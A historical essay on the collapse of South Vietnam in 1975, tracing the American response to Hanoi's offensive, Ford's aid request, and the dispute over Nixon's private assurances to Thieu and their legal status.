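In mid-December 1974 North Vietnamese troops, backed by tanks and artillery, began taking the district towns of Phuoc Long, a thinly populated province on the Cambodian border. They captured its capital, Phuoc Binh, 75 miles north of Saigon (The VVA Veteran, 2025), on 6 January 1975. Thieu told Ford that the town had over 26,000 inhabitants and that its capture was "the most massive and the most blatant violation" of the Paris Accords.

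If Nixon had meant what he wrote about reacting to "any violation", Phuoc Long clearly qualified. Whether it met the narrower test of threatening South Vietnam's survival is less clear. The CIA's *The Situation in Indochina* (1975), a briefing from 7 January, described most of the communist gains as remote areas held by local forces. Saigon had kept its regular troops back to defend roads and towns nearer the capital. But the agency also reported that the communists were stronger and better supplied than at any time in the war. They had 187,000 combat troops in the South, against 149,000 at the ceasefire, and had sent about 163,500 soldiers down the trail to South Vietnam, southern Laos and Cambodia since January 1973.

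The CIA did not expect a general offensive that year, but it judged that Hanoi would probably commit some of its reserve divisions if it saw a weakness caused by aid cuts, political trouble in Saigon or "a firm rejection by the US".

On the morning of the briefing, Kissinger chaired a meeting of the WSAG, the committee that had planned the unused air strikes of 1973. *Memorandum From William Smyser and Clinton Granger of the National Security Council* lists the measures he meant to present to Ford afterwards. The United States would give South Vietnam landing ships and mines, send the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* into the Gulf of Tonkin, move six B-52s to Thailand and station a squadron of F-4 fighters at Clark, its air base in the Philippines. These measures were all signals, and the funding ban did not prohibit them because none involved an attack.

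Kissinger was not enthusiastic about the signals when he raised them with Ford. In a conversation published by the Office of the Historian, he said that North Vietnam understood only "massive brutality" and that signals would merely cause "a little hell here". He considered extra money more important, and Ford readily agreed to ask for it. Smyser and Granger reported that Washington had made some decisions about the signals but not carried them out, and that there was "a great deal of confusion" in the bureaucracy.

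A task force led by the carrier *Enterprise* left Subic Bay in the Philippines on 7 January, just as Phuoc Binh fell, prompting speculation that it was bound for the Vietnamese coast. Four days later it passed through the Malacca Strait towards the Indian Ocean. The speculation ended when the New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. naval force through strait* reported that private pilots had spotted it there. Hanoi could see that the ships had gone elsewhere, and the deployment was probably less of a threat than leaving them in port would have been.

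On 28 January Ford asked Congress for $300 million, the difference between what it had authorised for the year and what it had appropriated. Congress had not approved the money when the main offensive began in March.

### What Hanoi concluded

In October 1974, North Vietnam's Politburo and the party's military committee debated whether American troops would return if large attacks brought Saigon close to collapse. General Van Tien Dung, who commanded the final offensive, describes the meeting in his memoir *Our Great Spring Victory*. The leaders considered Watergate, the American recession and the falling aid to Thieu. Le Duan, the party's first secretary, concluded that the United States, having left, "could hardly jump back in", and that it could not save Saigon even if it did intervene.

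In his memoir, published a year after the victory, Dung flatters the party about its foresight. But Le Duan made a similar case at the time, in a letter of 10 October 1974 to Pham Hung, the party's senior official in the South. He also urged haste, because if Hanoi waited another ten or fifteen years, Saigon might recover and rival powers might step in.

The Politburo met again in Hanoi from 18 December to 8 January, during the battle for Phuoc Long. General Tran Van Tra, a southern commander, had come north to argue for attacking the province after the general staff cut back his plans. Le Duan let him go ahead on condition that he was sure to win. According to Vietnamese accounts of the meeting, Pham Van Dong, the prime minister, joked that the Americans would not come back even if someone offered them candy. When the province fell and no American bombers came, the leaders approved a plan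 to win the war in two years, with large attacks in 1975 and a general offensive in 1976. If the chance arose, they would finish the war in 1975.

American inaction at Phuoc Long gave Le Duan easy confirmation of the main conclusion he had already reached in October, after Nixon's resignation and the aid cuts and more than a year after the funding ban, so it would be too much to say that it decided the war. Even then the communist leaders allowed themselves two years to win, and they sped up only after the South began to collapse. At a National Security Council meeting on 9 April, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Ford that new communist instructions called for final victory in 1975 instead of 1976 because the gains had far exceeded expectations (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *NSC Meeting, 4/9/1975*, 1975).

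Phuoc Long was the last time an American response might have changed Hanoi's calculations before Hanoi committed itself. Stationing a few bombers in Thailand might have made the Politburo more cautious, though its members knew as well as Ford did that the law barred the bombers from attacking.

### Saigon's reliance on American aircraft

South Vietnam's generals had planned for a war in which the United States would provide air support. At the April meeting, General Frederick Weyand, the army chief of staff, reminded Ford of a report he had written after visiting South Vietnam in July 1973, just as Congress was enacting the funding ban. The South's leaders had told him then that a communist attack was only a matter of time and that "they were counting on the intervention of U.S. air power" when it came. When Weyand returned in the spring of 1975, he found that they still hoped for it.

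The hope affected how they organised their forces. Since the ceasefire, Weyand said, the army had prepared for a political struggle over villages and population. It had spread its divisions across the country to hold territory and kept no strategic reserve. South Vietnam now urgently needed to turn its territorial troops into 27 regular regiments. Weyand thought it would have done so long before if its leaders had expected "this kind of military challenge". An army spread out like this could not mass against a concentrated attack, a weakness that American aircraft had made up for in 1972.

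As aid shrank, South Vietnam's leaders had considered giving up the north and the highlands and holding a smaller area around Saigon and the Mekong Delta. Weyand thought this plan sound in principle, but Thieu put off adopting it until he had almost no time left. On 10 March 1975 North Vietnam attacked Ban Me Thuot, in the Central Highlands, and took it within two days. Thieu then ordered his troops out of the rest of the highlands.

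Kissinger told the Senate Appropriations Committee that Thieu ordered the retreat partly because he had concluded that Congress would not give him adequate aid that year, and he wanted to save a year's supplies. The soldiers' families lived near their posts and left with them. Refugees joined the columns, the roads jammed, and officers and men began to think about saving their own relatives. A shortage of parts left only six of the air force's 20 C-130 transports able to fly. South Vietnam abandoned perhaps $800 million worth of equipment in the retreat from the highlands and the north, more than Congress had appropriated for the whole year.

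American promises had contributed to this disaster. For two years they gave Thieu a reason not to withdraw to shorter defensive lines, and when he stopped believing the promises, he tried to carry out the withdrawal in a few days.

### Thieu's appeal for the bombers

Ford wrote to Thieu on 22 March that North Vietnam's offensive amounted to tearing up the Paris Accords by force. He said he was determined that America should "stand firmly behind the Republic of Vietnam" and was consulting his advisers on actions that "the situation may require and the law permit". Thieu almost certainly noticed that this wording limited Ford to actions the law allowed.

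Thieu answered Ford on 25 March, as the northern provinces were falling and Saigon was under threat. This time he brought up retaliation. He reminded Ford that South Vietnam had signed the Paris Accords not out of trust in Hanoi but because it had received "firm pledges" that the United States would "retaliate swiftly and vigorously" against any violation and would supply adequate aid. He called these pledges the most important guarantees of the agreement. He also quoted the assurance in Ford's August 1974 message that existing commitments were valid.

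Thieu asked for "a brief but intensive B-52 air strike" on North Vietnamese troops and supply bases inside South Vietnam, as heavy as the bombing at the worst moments of 1972, and for the means to hold off the offensive. He did not ask for American troops or for an attack on the North like the one Nixon had ordered in December 1972.

Ford also wrote to Thieu on the 25th, in a letter that Martin and Weyand were to take to Saigon. He regretted that events "which neither of us could completely control" had reduced American aid, and promised to press Congress for more. He referred to "our commitment" to South Vietnam, but defined the American intention as helping to secure the country's economy and its ability to defend itself. Thieu wrote about the same commitment that day but, unlike Ford, thought it included bombing.

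Ford would have had to go to Congress to send the B-52s, as he had promised the House in June 1973 when he was Republican leader. The War Powers Resolution possibly offered another route. Kissinger told him on 9 April that officials had once concluded that the resolution superseded the funding ban, but that Nixon's administration had chosen not to claim this. The two men were discussing whether troops could protect an evacuation, and neither suggested using the argument to bomb. None of the options Kissinger set out that day included air strikes.

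### The request for $722 million

After returning from Saigon, Weyand recommended $722 million in military aid, which included the $300 million Ford had already requested and another $422 million. The justification sent to the Senate Committee on Appropriations gives a breakdown.

| Purpose | Millions of dollars | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, vehicles and weapons | 264.3 | 114 tanks, 744 howitzers, about 100,000 rifles |
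| Ammunition | 251.8 | Sixty days of intense ground combat |
| Supply operations | 93.7 | Packing and transport, much of it by air |
| Aircraft | 44.9 | Two transports, engines and spare parts |
| Other supplies | 38.8 | Fuel, repair parts, medicine |
| Electronic equipment | 21.4 | Radios and field telephones |
| Missiles | 7.0 | 114 anti-tank launchers |

With this equipment, Weyand hoped to rebuild four infantry divisions, convert twelve ranger groups into four more divisions, and upgrade the 27 territorial regiments. He told Ford that the South was "on the brink of total military defeat" and that everyone agreed its long-range prospects were "just impossible", and he did not promise that the equipment would save the country. If the money was approved, South Vietnam would need another $1.3 billion for the following year.

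Most of the others at the 9 April meeting were more pessimistic. Colby counted 18 North Vietnamese divisions in the South against seven that Saigon had ready for combat, and expected the war to end by early summer. James Schlesinger, now defense secretary, said Vietnam "is gone" and wanted to ask for $300 million to gain time to get the Americans out. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought $722 million would be wasted and said American units would have to give up some of their own equipment. William Clements, the deputy defense secretary, said the shipments could not arrive in time. Colby suggested asking Congress to help one or two million Vietnamese leave.

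Kissinger favoured the larger sum because it was the only figure backed by a military study, it would help Saigon negotiate, and it would put the United States in the best position to extract its people. He warned that asking for nothing would cause an immediate collapse for which America would be to blame. Ford agreed. He conceded that Congress might refuse, "but at least, on the record, we have to say what will do it."

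On 10 April 1975 Ford asked a joint session of Congress for $722 million in military aid and $250 million in economic and humanitarian aid, and wanted an answer by the 19th. His advisers did not expect the money to save South Vietnam, but he wanted to be able to show that he had asked for enough, and the administration feared that a smaller request might set off a panic around the roughly 6,000 Americans in the country. Ford also asked Congress to clarify whether he could use troops in an evacuation, but he did not ask for authority to bomb.

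### Kissinger before the senators

Kissinger defended the request before the Senate Appropriations Committee on 15 April, a week after Senator Henry Jackson had publicly alleged secret agreements with Saigon. He said the United States had "no legal obligation" to South Vietnam "of which the Congress is not aware", but that it did have "a deep moral obligation", based on the history of American involvement and the South's continuing efforts.

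John Stennis, one of the two senators Nixon had recruited in January 1973 to press Thieu into signing, asked about any side agreements, "expressed or implied", that promised further aid in return. Stennis was sympathetic and thought evidence of a promise might "turn this thing around some".

Kissinger replied that the Paris Accords allowed the United States to replace South Vietnam's weapons but did not require it to. In 1973, he said, the negotiators had expressed the view that Congress would be generous if the South took over its own defence. They had been "in no position to make a commitment for the Congress", and he considered even "promises" the wrong word for their statements. He added that he was not relying on "these so-called secret commitments which nobody has claimed or invoked".

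Thieu had invoked Nixon's guarantees three weeks earlier in a letter to Ford. Kissinger may have meant that nobody in the administration had cited them as a reason to vote for the money, which was true. But Stennis had asked what was promised, and Kissinger's answer gave him no information about Nixon's letters or Thieu's appeal.

In place of the letters, Kissinger submitted a collection of public statements. In most of them, officials had carefully avoided the question of renewed American military action. When asked in January 1973 whether troops might return, Kissinger had declined to speculate about hypothetical situations. In April, Richardson had said he could not rule out bombing. The San Clemente communiqué came closest to a pledge. In it, Nixon and Thieu agreed that serious violations would call for "appropriately vigorous reactions", but Nixon qualified his offer of military supplies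 with a reference to American constitutional processes, a phrase that does not accompany his private promises.

The last item was an interview that Tran Van Lam, Thieu's former foreign minister, had given in Saigon the day before. Lam said that Nixon had promised to "react immediately and vigorously" to a large offensive, but that nobody had signed a secret agreement. By including the interview at the end of a long document, Kissinger gave the committee the substance of the private assurance in Lam's words rather than his own.

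He made a better argument about deterrence. He accepted that the public wanted no more American intervention, but said it was one thing for Hanoi to think this probable and "another for them to know it as a certainty". He argued that once the threat of intervention was gone, the United States should have given more aid to compensate, but it had given less.

The senators mostly wanted to know what the money would achieve. John McClellan, the chairman, asked how long it would last, and Kissinger guessed 60 to 90 days. Edward Brooke said he could not vote for aid that would only prolong the killing. John Pastore suspected the purpose was cosmetic, and asked whether the South lacked equipment or morale. Kissinger said it lacked morale, for many reasons, including the lack of equipment. Milton Young, who had opposed entering the war, thought America was obliged to do something for people it had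 talked into fighting.

### The refusal and Thieu's resignation

On 17 April the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected further military aid, and the $722 million never reached a vote in either house. Kissinger accepted defeat that day, telling newspaper editors in a speech that "the Viet-Nam debate has now run its course," according to a State Department bulletin held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

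Thieu resigned on 21 April, as the defence of Xuan Loc, the last strong position east of Saigon, gave way. In a long and bitter televised speech, he told South Vietnamese for the first time in any detail how he had come to sign the Paris Accords. He said that he had resisted terms that left northern troops in the South, and that Nixon had threatened to cut off aid but had also promised to respond if Hanoi attacked again. He said the Americans had agreed to replace lost weapons one for one and had not done so. He called their conduct inhumane and irresponsible.

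Vice President Tran Van Huong succeeded Thieu and held office for a week, then handed over to General Duong Van Minh, whom some in Saigon hoped Hanoi would accept as a negotiator. Hanoi was not interested, and Minh surrendered on 30 April.

### Whether aid or bombing could have saved South Vietnam

Historians who blame Washington point to the balance of forces before the collapse. Lewis Sorley, in *A Better War* (1999), argues that the South had become able to defend itself with continued American support, which Congress then withdrew. George Veith, in *Black April* (2012), uses Vietnamese sources to make a similar case, though he also faults Thieu's decisions. Their case is supported by Dung, who wrote in his memoir that shortages had reduced Saigon's firepower by nearly 60 per cent and its mobility by half, so that Thieu had to fight "a poor man's war". Weyand told Ford that about 600 South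 Vietnamese soldiers had been killed every week in 1974, and took this as proof that the South had been willing to fight.

On the other side, Gabriel Kolko, in *Anatomy of a War* (1985), attributes the collapse to a corrupt and dependent state that no amount of aid could have repaired. James Willbanks, in *Abandoning Vietnam* (2004), holds both governments responsible. He argues that the Americans built an army that relied on US air power and then withdrew it, but that Saigon's poor leadership turned a defeat into a rout. The CIA's January briefing, two months before the offensive, gives this side some support. The agency reported that the aid cuts had so far had "little impact on Saigon's overall position", although they had made South Vietnamese troops less aggressive and readier to abandon remote outposts.

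Ford's request for $722 million came too late, and most of the people who recommended it to him or debated it with him knew that. If more money had come in the summer of 1974, Thieu would have had more fuel, parts and ammunition and less reason to despair of Congress, and he might not have ordered the retreat that wrecked his army. But he would still have been defending a long border against an enemy that could choose where to attack, and he would have needed similar sums every year from a Congress that was tired of paying.

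Bombing had a better chance of stopping an offensive, at least for a time. North Vietnam sent conventional divisions down a few roads in 1975, as it had in 1972, when the South, with American air support, defeated what Weyand counted as 16 divisions. B-52 strikes in the second week of March might well have slowed the attack in the highlands and steadied the defenders. By the time Thieu asked for them on 25 March, his army in the north was disintegrating, and bombing could not have restored it. Hanoi could also have waited and attacked again, as it did after 1972, and Ford or his successor would have had to be willing to bomb each time.

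## April to June 1975: the letters come to light

On 8 April 1975, with North Vietnam's army closing in on Saigon, Senator Henry Jackson told the Senate that the United States and South Vietnam had made "secret agreements" that nobody had ever acknowledged. Jackson, a Washington State Democrat who was running for president, said he had this on reliable information. He had not seen any documents himself but was relying on someone who told him that the National Security Council had copies. He added that nobody knew when President Ford had learned of all the agreements. The White House press office typed out the passage and kept it in a file titled *Indochina*, held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

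### Jackson's charge and Nessen's answers

Ron Nessen, Ford's press secretary, replied the next day with a prepared statement. He said that Nixon had given his assurances about aid and enforcement "clearly and publicly", and that this public policy reflected confidential exchanges with Thieu. He said the private exchanges did not differ "in substance" from the public statements. The 1973 funding ban had in any case ruled out an American military response.

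Reporters spent much of the briefing trying to find out whether Nixon had promised Thieu military force. According to the White House transcript, *News Conference #186* (1975), Nessen said the exchanges were both written and spoken and included letters between the two presidents. He had read only the American side, and only what he thought pertinent. One reporter pointed out that a "vigorous reaction" could mean anything from a stern note to B-52s. Nessen kept answering that the private wording differed from the public wording but the substance was the same. Asked whether it would be wrong to conclude that Nixon had meant military force, he said he didn't want to tell reporters "what conclusions to reach".

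Nessen was more forthcoming about what Ford knew. He said that a day or so after taking office, Ford had received a National Security Council paper presenting all the assurances given to South Vietnam. If so, Ford was briefed on the promises just after he renewed them in a message of 9 August 1974, which told Thieu that existing American commitments were still valid. He had then had eight months to find out what they were. Asked whether Ford was confident that he had seen everything, Nessen said, "So far as he knows."

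On 11 April Nessen tried again, complaining that reporters had confused private communications, which governments exchange every day, with secret commitments, meaning ones that Congress and the public did not know about. He said that Ford knew of no secret commitments, that Kissinger and Haig denied there had been any, and that Nixon had never said there were. As far as Nessen knew, Ford had not asked Nixon. Haig's denial is odd, since he had personally told Thieu in January 1973 that Nixon would be able to "react violently" to violations. When Nessen said that anyone alleging secret agreements should produce evidence, a reporter replied that the White House had the evidence.

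In the White House transcript of that briefing, another reporter raised the better objection that Nixon had given Thieu the private assurances before the Paris Accords were signed, whereas the public statements Nessen was citing came afterwards. Nessen stopped him and said that they were "playing with words and semantics". But the order mattered, because only a promise made before the signing could have persuaded Thieu to sign.

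### Hung releases two letters

John Sparkman of Alabama, Fulbright's successor as chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Ford on 10 April to ask for the text of every understanding connected with the ceasefire. In the letter, which is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, he reminded Ford of what officials had said in 1973. Kissinger had told a press conference on 24 January that there were "no secret understandings". In February Secretary of State Rogers had assured the committee that the agreement would impose no further obligations on the United States. When Defense Secretary Richardson was asked on 8 May whether the country had any commitments if the ceasefire collapsed, he answered "No." Two days later, the House voted for the first time to stop the bombing of Cambodia.

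Ford refused Sparkman's request on 25 April. He argued that Nixon had declared the same policy and intentions in public, so there had been no secret. He also said that the government had already given Congress any document that could be read as an undertaking between governments, and that it was time to leave the "divisive debates" over Vietnam behind.

Five days later, on the day Saigon surrendered, South Vietnam's former minister of planning, Nguyen Tien Hung, released two of Nixon's letters to Thieu in Washington. The letters, dated 14 November 1972 and 5 January 1973, promised "swift and severe retaliatory action" and a response "with full force". Meanwhile, from an evacuation ship, Graham Martin, the last American ambassador, was telling reporters that "if we had kept our commitments" there would have been no need to evacuate. The White House had been carefully avoiding the word "commitments".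 Sparkman quoted Martin when he asked Ford for the documents again on 1 May.

James Abourezk of South Dakota, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on the separation of powers, made his own request on 2 May for four of Nixon's letters and two of Thieu's. He identified them by date, which shows that he knew about letters Hung had not released. He was about to hold hearings on executive agreements and had bills on the subject before him. He asked for an answer by 7 May but received a refusal on 27 May, after the main hearings were over. On 20 May the Foreign Relations Committee decided to study all commitments to South Vietnam. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader and the committee's acting chairman, wrote to Ford on 2 June to ask for a third time.

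Les Janka of the National Security Council staff called the affair "this mess" in a note to Philip Buchen, Ford's counsel. Part of the problem was that releasing the Thieu letters would make it harder for Ford to withhold Nixon's private letters and assurances to other leaders. The Foreign Relations Committee had been waiting since the previous autumn for information about assurances on arms sales that Nixon gave the Shah of Iran in 1972, and for presidential letters to the rulers of Saudi Arabia. Other members of Congress were asking about letters in which Nixon had reportedly promised Britain and France fair treatment for Concorde, their supersonic airliner.

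On 13 May Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former chief of naval operations, testified at Abourezk's hearings that it was "quite clear" to him that Nixon had made verbal commitments to South Vietnam. He based this on a meeting on 30 November 1972 between Nixon, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Zumwalt couldn't repeat everything said there, and he described the commitment as "implicit" in a series of remarks. He suggested that Abourezk get the tape of the meeting, and on 9 June Abourezk asked Ford for that too.

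### Ford's grounds for refusing

Ford relied mainly on confidentiality. He told Abourezk that heads of state had to be able to write to each other in confidence, and that this principle still bound him even though someone had published two of the letters without permission. His concern was reasonable, since other leaders would certainly have noticed if he had published his predecessor's correspondence. But he could have shown the letters to the committees in secret, as the Case Act allowed. Sparkman also argued that confidentiality could hardly justify withholding the letters now that two were public and the South Vietnamese government had fallen.

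Ford did not use the words "executive privilege" in either refusal, although Barry Roth, a lawyer in Buchen's office, described the first one as dealing with it. Roth's memorandum is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *National Security Council* (1975). The National Security Council staff made the claim more directly in June, in a draft reply about the tape, arguing that a president's advisers had to be able to speak frankly and that their deliberations were therefore "privileged". Scowcroft wanted to include this argument so that nobody would think such material was available whenever no court order prevented its release, but Buchen left it out of the reply he sent. The argument suited the tape, on which Nixon was consulting his military advisers, better than the letters, in which he was telling a foreign leader what the United States would do.

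The court order arose from *Nixon v. Sampson*, a lawsuit over the papers and tapes that Nixon left behind when he resigned. On 21 October 1974 Judge Charles Richey barred the government from searching or disclosing them except for limited purposes. Buchen told Abourezk that the order effectively required the consent of Nixon or his lawyer. Abourezk replied that Richey had amended it the next day to allow use of the materials for "current government business" once Nixon's lawyer had been notified. He argued that writing laws on executive agreements was surely government business, so notifying the lawyer was enough.

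Nixon's lawyer, Herbert Miller, objected "strenuously". In a letter held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, he pointed out that even the Watergate special prosecutor had not obtained materials through the clause on government business, and he threatened to seek sanctions if the White House gave Abourezk the tape. Buchen's office then drafted another refusal. Another part of the amended order required Buchen and Miller to conduct any search together, so Miller could at least cause a long delay.

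The order did constrain the White House, but it was a weaker reason for withholding the letters because the National Security Council had its own copies. Roth admitted that this made the facts "complicated", though he still thought the government needed Nixon's consent to release the letters. Neither of Ford's refusals mentioned the order. The order was also convenient for the White House. Roth had told Buchen on 3 June that the White House could refuse requests for Nixon's papers on its own, but would be in a stronger "litigating and public relations position" if Nixon or his lawyer had refused first.

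Congress could also cite a provision, introduced by Fulbright in 1971, that required every federal agency to give the two foreign affairs committees any information they requested about matters within their jurisdiction. James Michel, a State Department lawyer, studied it for Monroe Leigh, the department's legal adviser, in July 1975. Michel found that Fulbright had been angry about the administration's refusal to release its military aid plans for Cambodia. He concluded that the provision only reinforced duties the department had under other laws, and that no act of Congress could reduce the president's constitutional authority to withhold information. Leigh agreed. The administration was also claiming the right to judge what the president could constitutionally withhold.

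The White House copies of the autumn letters, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, carry declassification stamps from 1990.

### Did the public statements match the letters?

Nessen's defence rested on the words "in substance". To support it, the White House gave reporters extracts from Nixon's public statements of 1973. The table compares these extracts and Nixon's television address of 23 January with the strongest promises in the letters.

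| Date | Form | Addressed to | What would bring a response | What the response would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 1972 | Letter | Thieu | "Any violation" | "Swift and severe retaliatory action" |
| 17 December 1972 | Letter | Thieu | A violation | The bombing of the North, as an example |
| 5 January 1973 | Letter | Thieu | A violation by the North | "Full force" |
| 17 January 1973 | Letter | Thieu | "Violations" | The United States "will react vigorously" |
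| 23 January 1973 | Television address | The American public | None stated | None stated |
| 15 March 1973 | News conference | Reporters, as a warning to Hanoi | A violation | None named; a reminder of Nixon's past actions |
| 3 April 1973 | Communiqué with Thieu | The public | Threats to "the basis of the Agreement" | "Appropriately vigorous reactions" |
| 3 May 1973 | Foreign policy report | Congress | Violations | Nixon would not "tolerate" them |

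Nessen was right about aid. Nixon was, if anything, more specific in the San Clemente communiqué than in the letters. He said the United States would provide "adequate and substantial" economic help for the rest of 1973 and that he would ask Congress for enough to keep South Vietnam's economy stable the following year. Kissinger had also written to Senator Edward Kennedy in March 1974 that the United States had committed itself to South Vietnam "very substantially, politically and morally".

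Nessen also had some basis for his claim about retaliation. On 15 March 1973 Nixon suggested that, "based on my actions over the past four years", Hanoi should not lightly disregard his concern about violations. Anyone who remembered the B-52 raids of December 1972 would have thought of them. The foreign policy report went to Congress a week before the first House vote on Cambodia. Members who read and believed these statements could not later claim to be shocked that Nixon had considered bombing.

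But the public wording was weaker. On 23 January, in the speech that Thieu had waited anxiously to hear about, Nixon made no threat. He said he expected every party to do what the agreement required, and he offered Hanoi "a peace of reconciliation". In the San Clemente communiqué he said that the United States would view the breach of any provision with "great and continuing concern", but that only actions threatening the basis of the agreement would call for "appropriately vigorous" reactions. In November he had promised Thieu a strong and rapid reaction to "any violation". A diplomatic protest could count as an "appropriately vigorous" reaction, but not as "swift and severe retaliatory action".

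Nessen and Ford insisted that the public and private assurances were the same, but they described them inconsistently. Nessen's statement came closest to the letter of 17 January, with its promise to "react vigorously", but he said that the promise applied to "major" violations. Ford changed this to "massive" violations in his letter to Sparkman, then dropped the adjective when he wrote to Abourezk a month later.

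Nixon's letters would have meant something different from his public statements even if the wording had been identical. In public he was mostly warning Hanoi, and a president who does not carry out a warning has only bluffed an enemy. In the letters he was making a promise to an ally and asking for something in return. Congress knew about the warning in 1973 and could decide that carrying it out was not worth another war. Members could not consider what the United States might owe Thieu for signing the Paris Accords, because nobody had told them about the exchange. The communiqué that Thieu issued jointly with Nixon came closest to revealing the exchange, but by then Thieu had already signed and the American troops had gone home.

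In his message to Congress of 28 January 1975, which asked for $300 million in aid, Ford wrote that the Americans, by signing the Paris Accords, had let Saigon know that their own forces would not protect it. They would only supply South Vietnam with what it needed to protect itself. Ten weeks later his press secretary said that Nixon had clearly and publicly promised to enforce the agreement. Both accounts could be fair readings of Nixon's vaguer public remarks, but only the press secretary's is compatible with the letters.

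### Leigh's argument

By May the White House needed a better answer for Sparkman, who could now compare two of the letters with the public statements. In a draft reply dated 9 May, Janka wrote that the letters "reflected unilateral statements of policy and intention" and that the administration had never regarded them as "a contractual agreement binding upon the Congress". He added that people at the time had fully understood the public statements to have the same content as the letters.

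Leigh revised the draft on 25 June and replaced that last sentence with a paragraph arguing that Nixon and Thieu had both expected the "definitive expression" of Nixon's intention to be public and to come around the time of the signing or shortly afterwards. Anyone who wanted to know the intent and effect of the letters, he concluded, should therefore read the speech of 23 January and the San Clemente communiqué. Leigh did not explain the cut, but it made his argument safer. He no longer had to show that the public and private versions matched, because a definitive public version would prevail wherever they differed.

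There is some evidence for this in the negotiations, where Thieu pressed for public assurances and Nixon offered them. But Thieu hoped public statements would strengthen the private promises, and Nixon never warned him in the letters that a weaker public statement would replace them. Thieu also signed the Paris Accords more than two months before the communiqué was issued, so it is unlikely that the communiqué defined what Nixon had promised him in return.

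Leigh's paragraph had another drawback as an answer to the Senate, because he said his conclusion was clear from "the entire series of exchanges", which Ford was refusing to let the senators read.

The draft also misdescribed Ford's April letter to Sparkman. Ford had written that neither administration had ever invoked private assurances as an argument for congressional action. That concerned what presidents had said to Congress and left open what Nixon had owed Thieu. According to Janka and Leigh, however, Ford had told Sparkman that the administration never regarded the letters as a binding contract. Ford did deny a contract in May, when he wrote to Abourezk that neither administration had regarded the documents as binding on "the U.S. Government". On 1 July Buchen sent Ford the reply to Sparkman for his signature. It used the narrower phrase about Congress, and Scowcroft and Leigh had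 approved it.

Others reached the same conclusion as Leigh. He recalled in a memorandum of 6 August that Kissinger had told the Foreign Relations Committee, and he himself had told Abourezk's subcommittee, that the letters were statements of Nixon's personal intention. Louis Henkin, a Columbia University law professor with no part in the affair, had given the administration more useful support by testifying that the two published letters were statements of political intention and not international agreements. Henkin's opinion deserves weight, but he was judging only what Hung had released, which did not include the letter of 17 January, in which Nixon listed his "guarantees" and wrote that the United States "will react vigorously".

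Leigh suggested comparing the letters to the Helsinki Accords, which Ford had just signed with the leaders of Canada, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe. The Accords were declarations of political intent with no binding legal effect, and Leigh correctly noted that governments often make such declarations. But the negotiators at Helsinki included a clause indicating that the text was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as an international agreement. Nixon put no such clause in his letters, and doing so would presumably have led Thieu to doubt the value of the guarantees.

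### The letters under American law

Leigh was clearly right that the letters did not bind Congress, but the senators wanted to know what Nixon had undertaken and whether he should have reported it. An executive agreement can commit the executive branch, or commit the country in the eyes of other governments, without forcing Congress to pay for anything. Such an agreement would still have fallen under the Case Act, so Nixon could have been required to report the letters even if, as Janka and Leigh said, they were not a contract binding on Congress.

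The word "unilateral" is also doubtful. In the letter of 5 January Nixon offered aid and retaliation if Thieu decided "to go with us", and Thieu then did so, which looks like an offer and an acceptance. But the two men never signed a common text setting out the guarantees, and Thieu's former foreign minister said in April 1975 that nobody had signed a secret agreement. It is also unclear whether they meant to create a legal duty, because Nixon wrote sometimes of his own "intention" and sometimes of American "guarantees".

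Much of this made little practical difference because of the funding ban. American courts have held since the nineteenth century that when a treaty conflicts with a later act of Congress, the act prevails as domestic law. So even if the Senate had approved Nixon's promise as a treaty in January 1973, no president could have lawfully spent money on bombing Vietnam after 15 August without a new law. Congress would also have had to appropriate money for the promised aid, because a treaty alone does not provide it.

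The remaining question was whether the Case Act required the administration to report the letters, which still depended on whether they were an international agreement or only statements of intention. The executive branch decided this itself, then cited its own decision when it told Congress that lawmakers had already received everything they were owed. This is the weakest part of the administration's position, because even if Leigh was right about the letters, the committees had no way to check.

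### The letters under international law

International law treats the promise differently, because a state usually cannot excuse itself from an obligation to another state by citing its own domestic law. Leigh's description of the letters as unilateral did not settle whether they were binding under international law, because the International Court of Justice had ruled six months before he wrote his draft that a purely unilateral statement can bind a state.

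The ruling came in the *Nuclear Tests* cases, which Australia and New Zealand brought to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. During 1974 the French president and his ministers announced publicly that that summer's atmospheric tests would be the last. On 20 December the court held that these announcements had created a legal obligation, so the dispute was over. It said that a unilateral undertaking was binding "if given publicly, and with an intent to be bound", even if nobody accepted it or gave anything in return. The court treated a head of state's public statements as acts of the state. It also cautioned that judges should interpret such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

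Nixon's letters meet only part of this test. He was head of state, and in January he wrote in the name of the United States. But he kept the letters private, which is the most obvious difference from the French announcements. France also made a definite promise to stop testing in the atmosphere, while Nixon promised to react without saying with what, for how long or to how serious a violation. A court reading those words restrictively might find that they left him free to do almost anything.

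Leigh's preference for the public statements creates a small difficulty, because the San Clemente communiqué was public and so meets the condition that the letters fail. If it really was the definitive expression of Nixon's intention, there is a stronger case for treating it than the letters as a binding declaration under the *Nuclear Tests* judgment. It would have bound the United States to little, since Nixon and Thieu agreed only that serious violations "would call for" appropriate reactions.

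An older case about a private promise between governments is more helpful to Thieu. In 1919 Denmark's envoy told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen, and asked Norway to treat Denmark's claim to Greenland the same way. Ihlen replied in conversation a few days later that Norway would make no difficulties. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that this answer bound Norway. So a promise can bind a state even if its leaders make it privately and only in speech. But Ihlen's government could keep his promise without anyone's help, because it only had to refrain from acting. Nixon had promised military action and aid, for which he would need money from Congress.

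Thieu could also have argued that the letters amounted to a treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as any written agreement between states under international law, including one made up of several related documents. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but never ratified it, and it did not come into force until 1980. But lawyers already regarded much of it as stating existing customary law, so it is a reasonable guide to how they would have judged the letters in 1975.

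Under Article 7, a head of state can conclude a treaty without producing special authorisation, so Thieu did not have to ask for proof that Nixon could speak for the United States. Under Article 46, a state cannot escape a treaty on the ground that its leader ignored domestic rules about who may conclude one, unless the violation was "manifest" and the rule was of fundamental importance. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting normally and in good faith.

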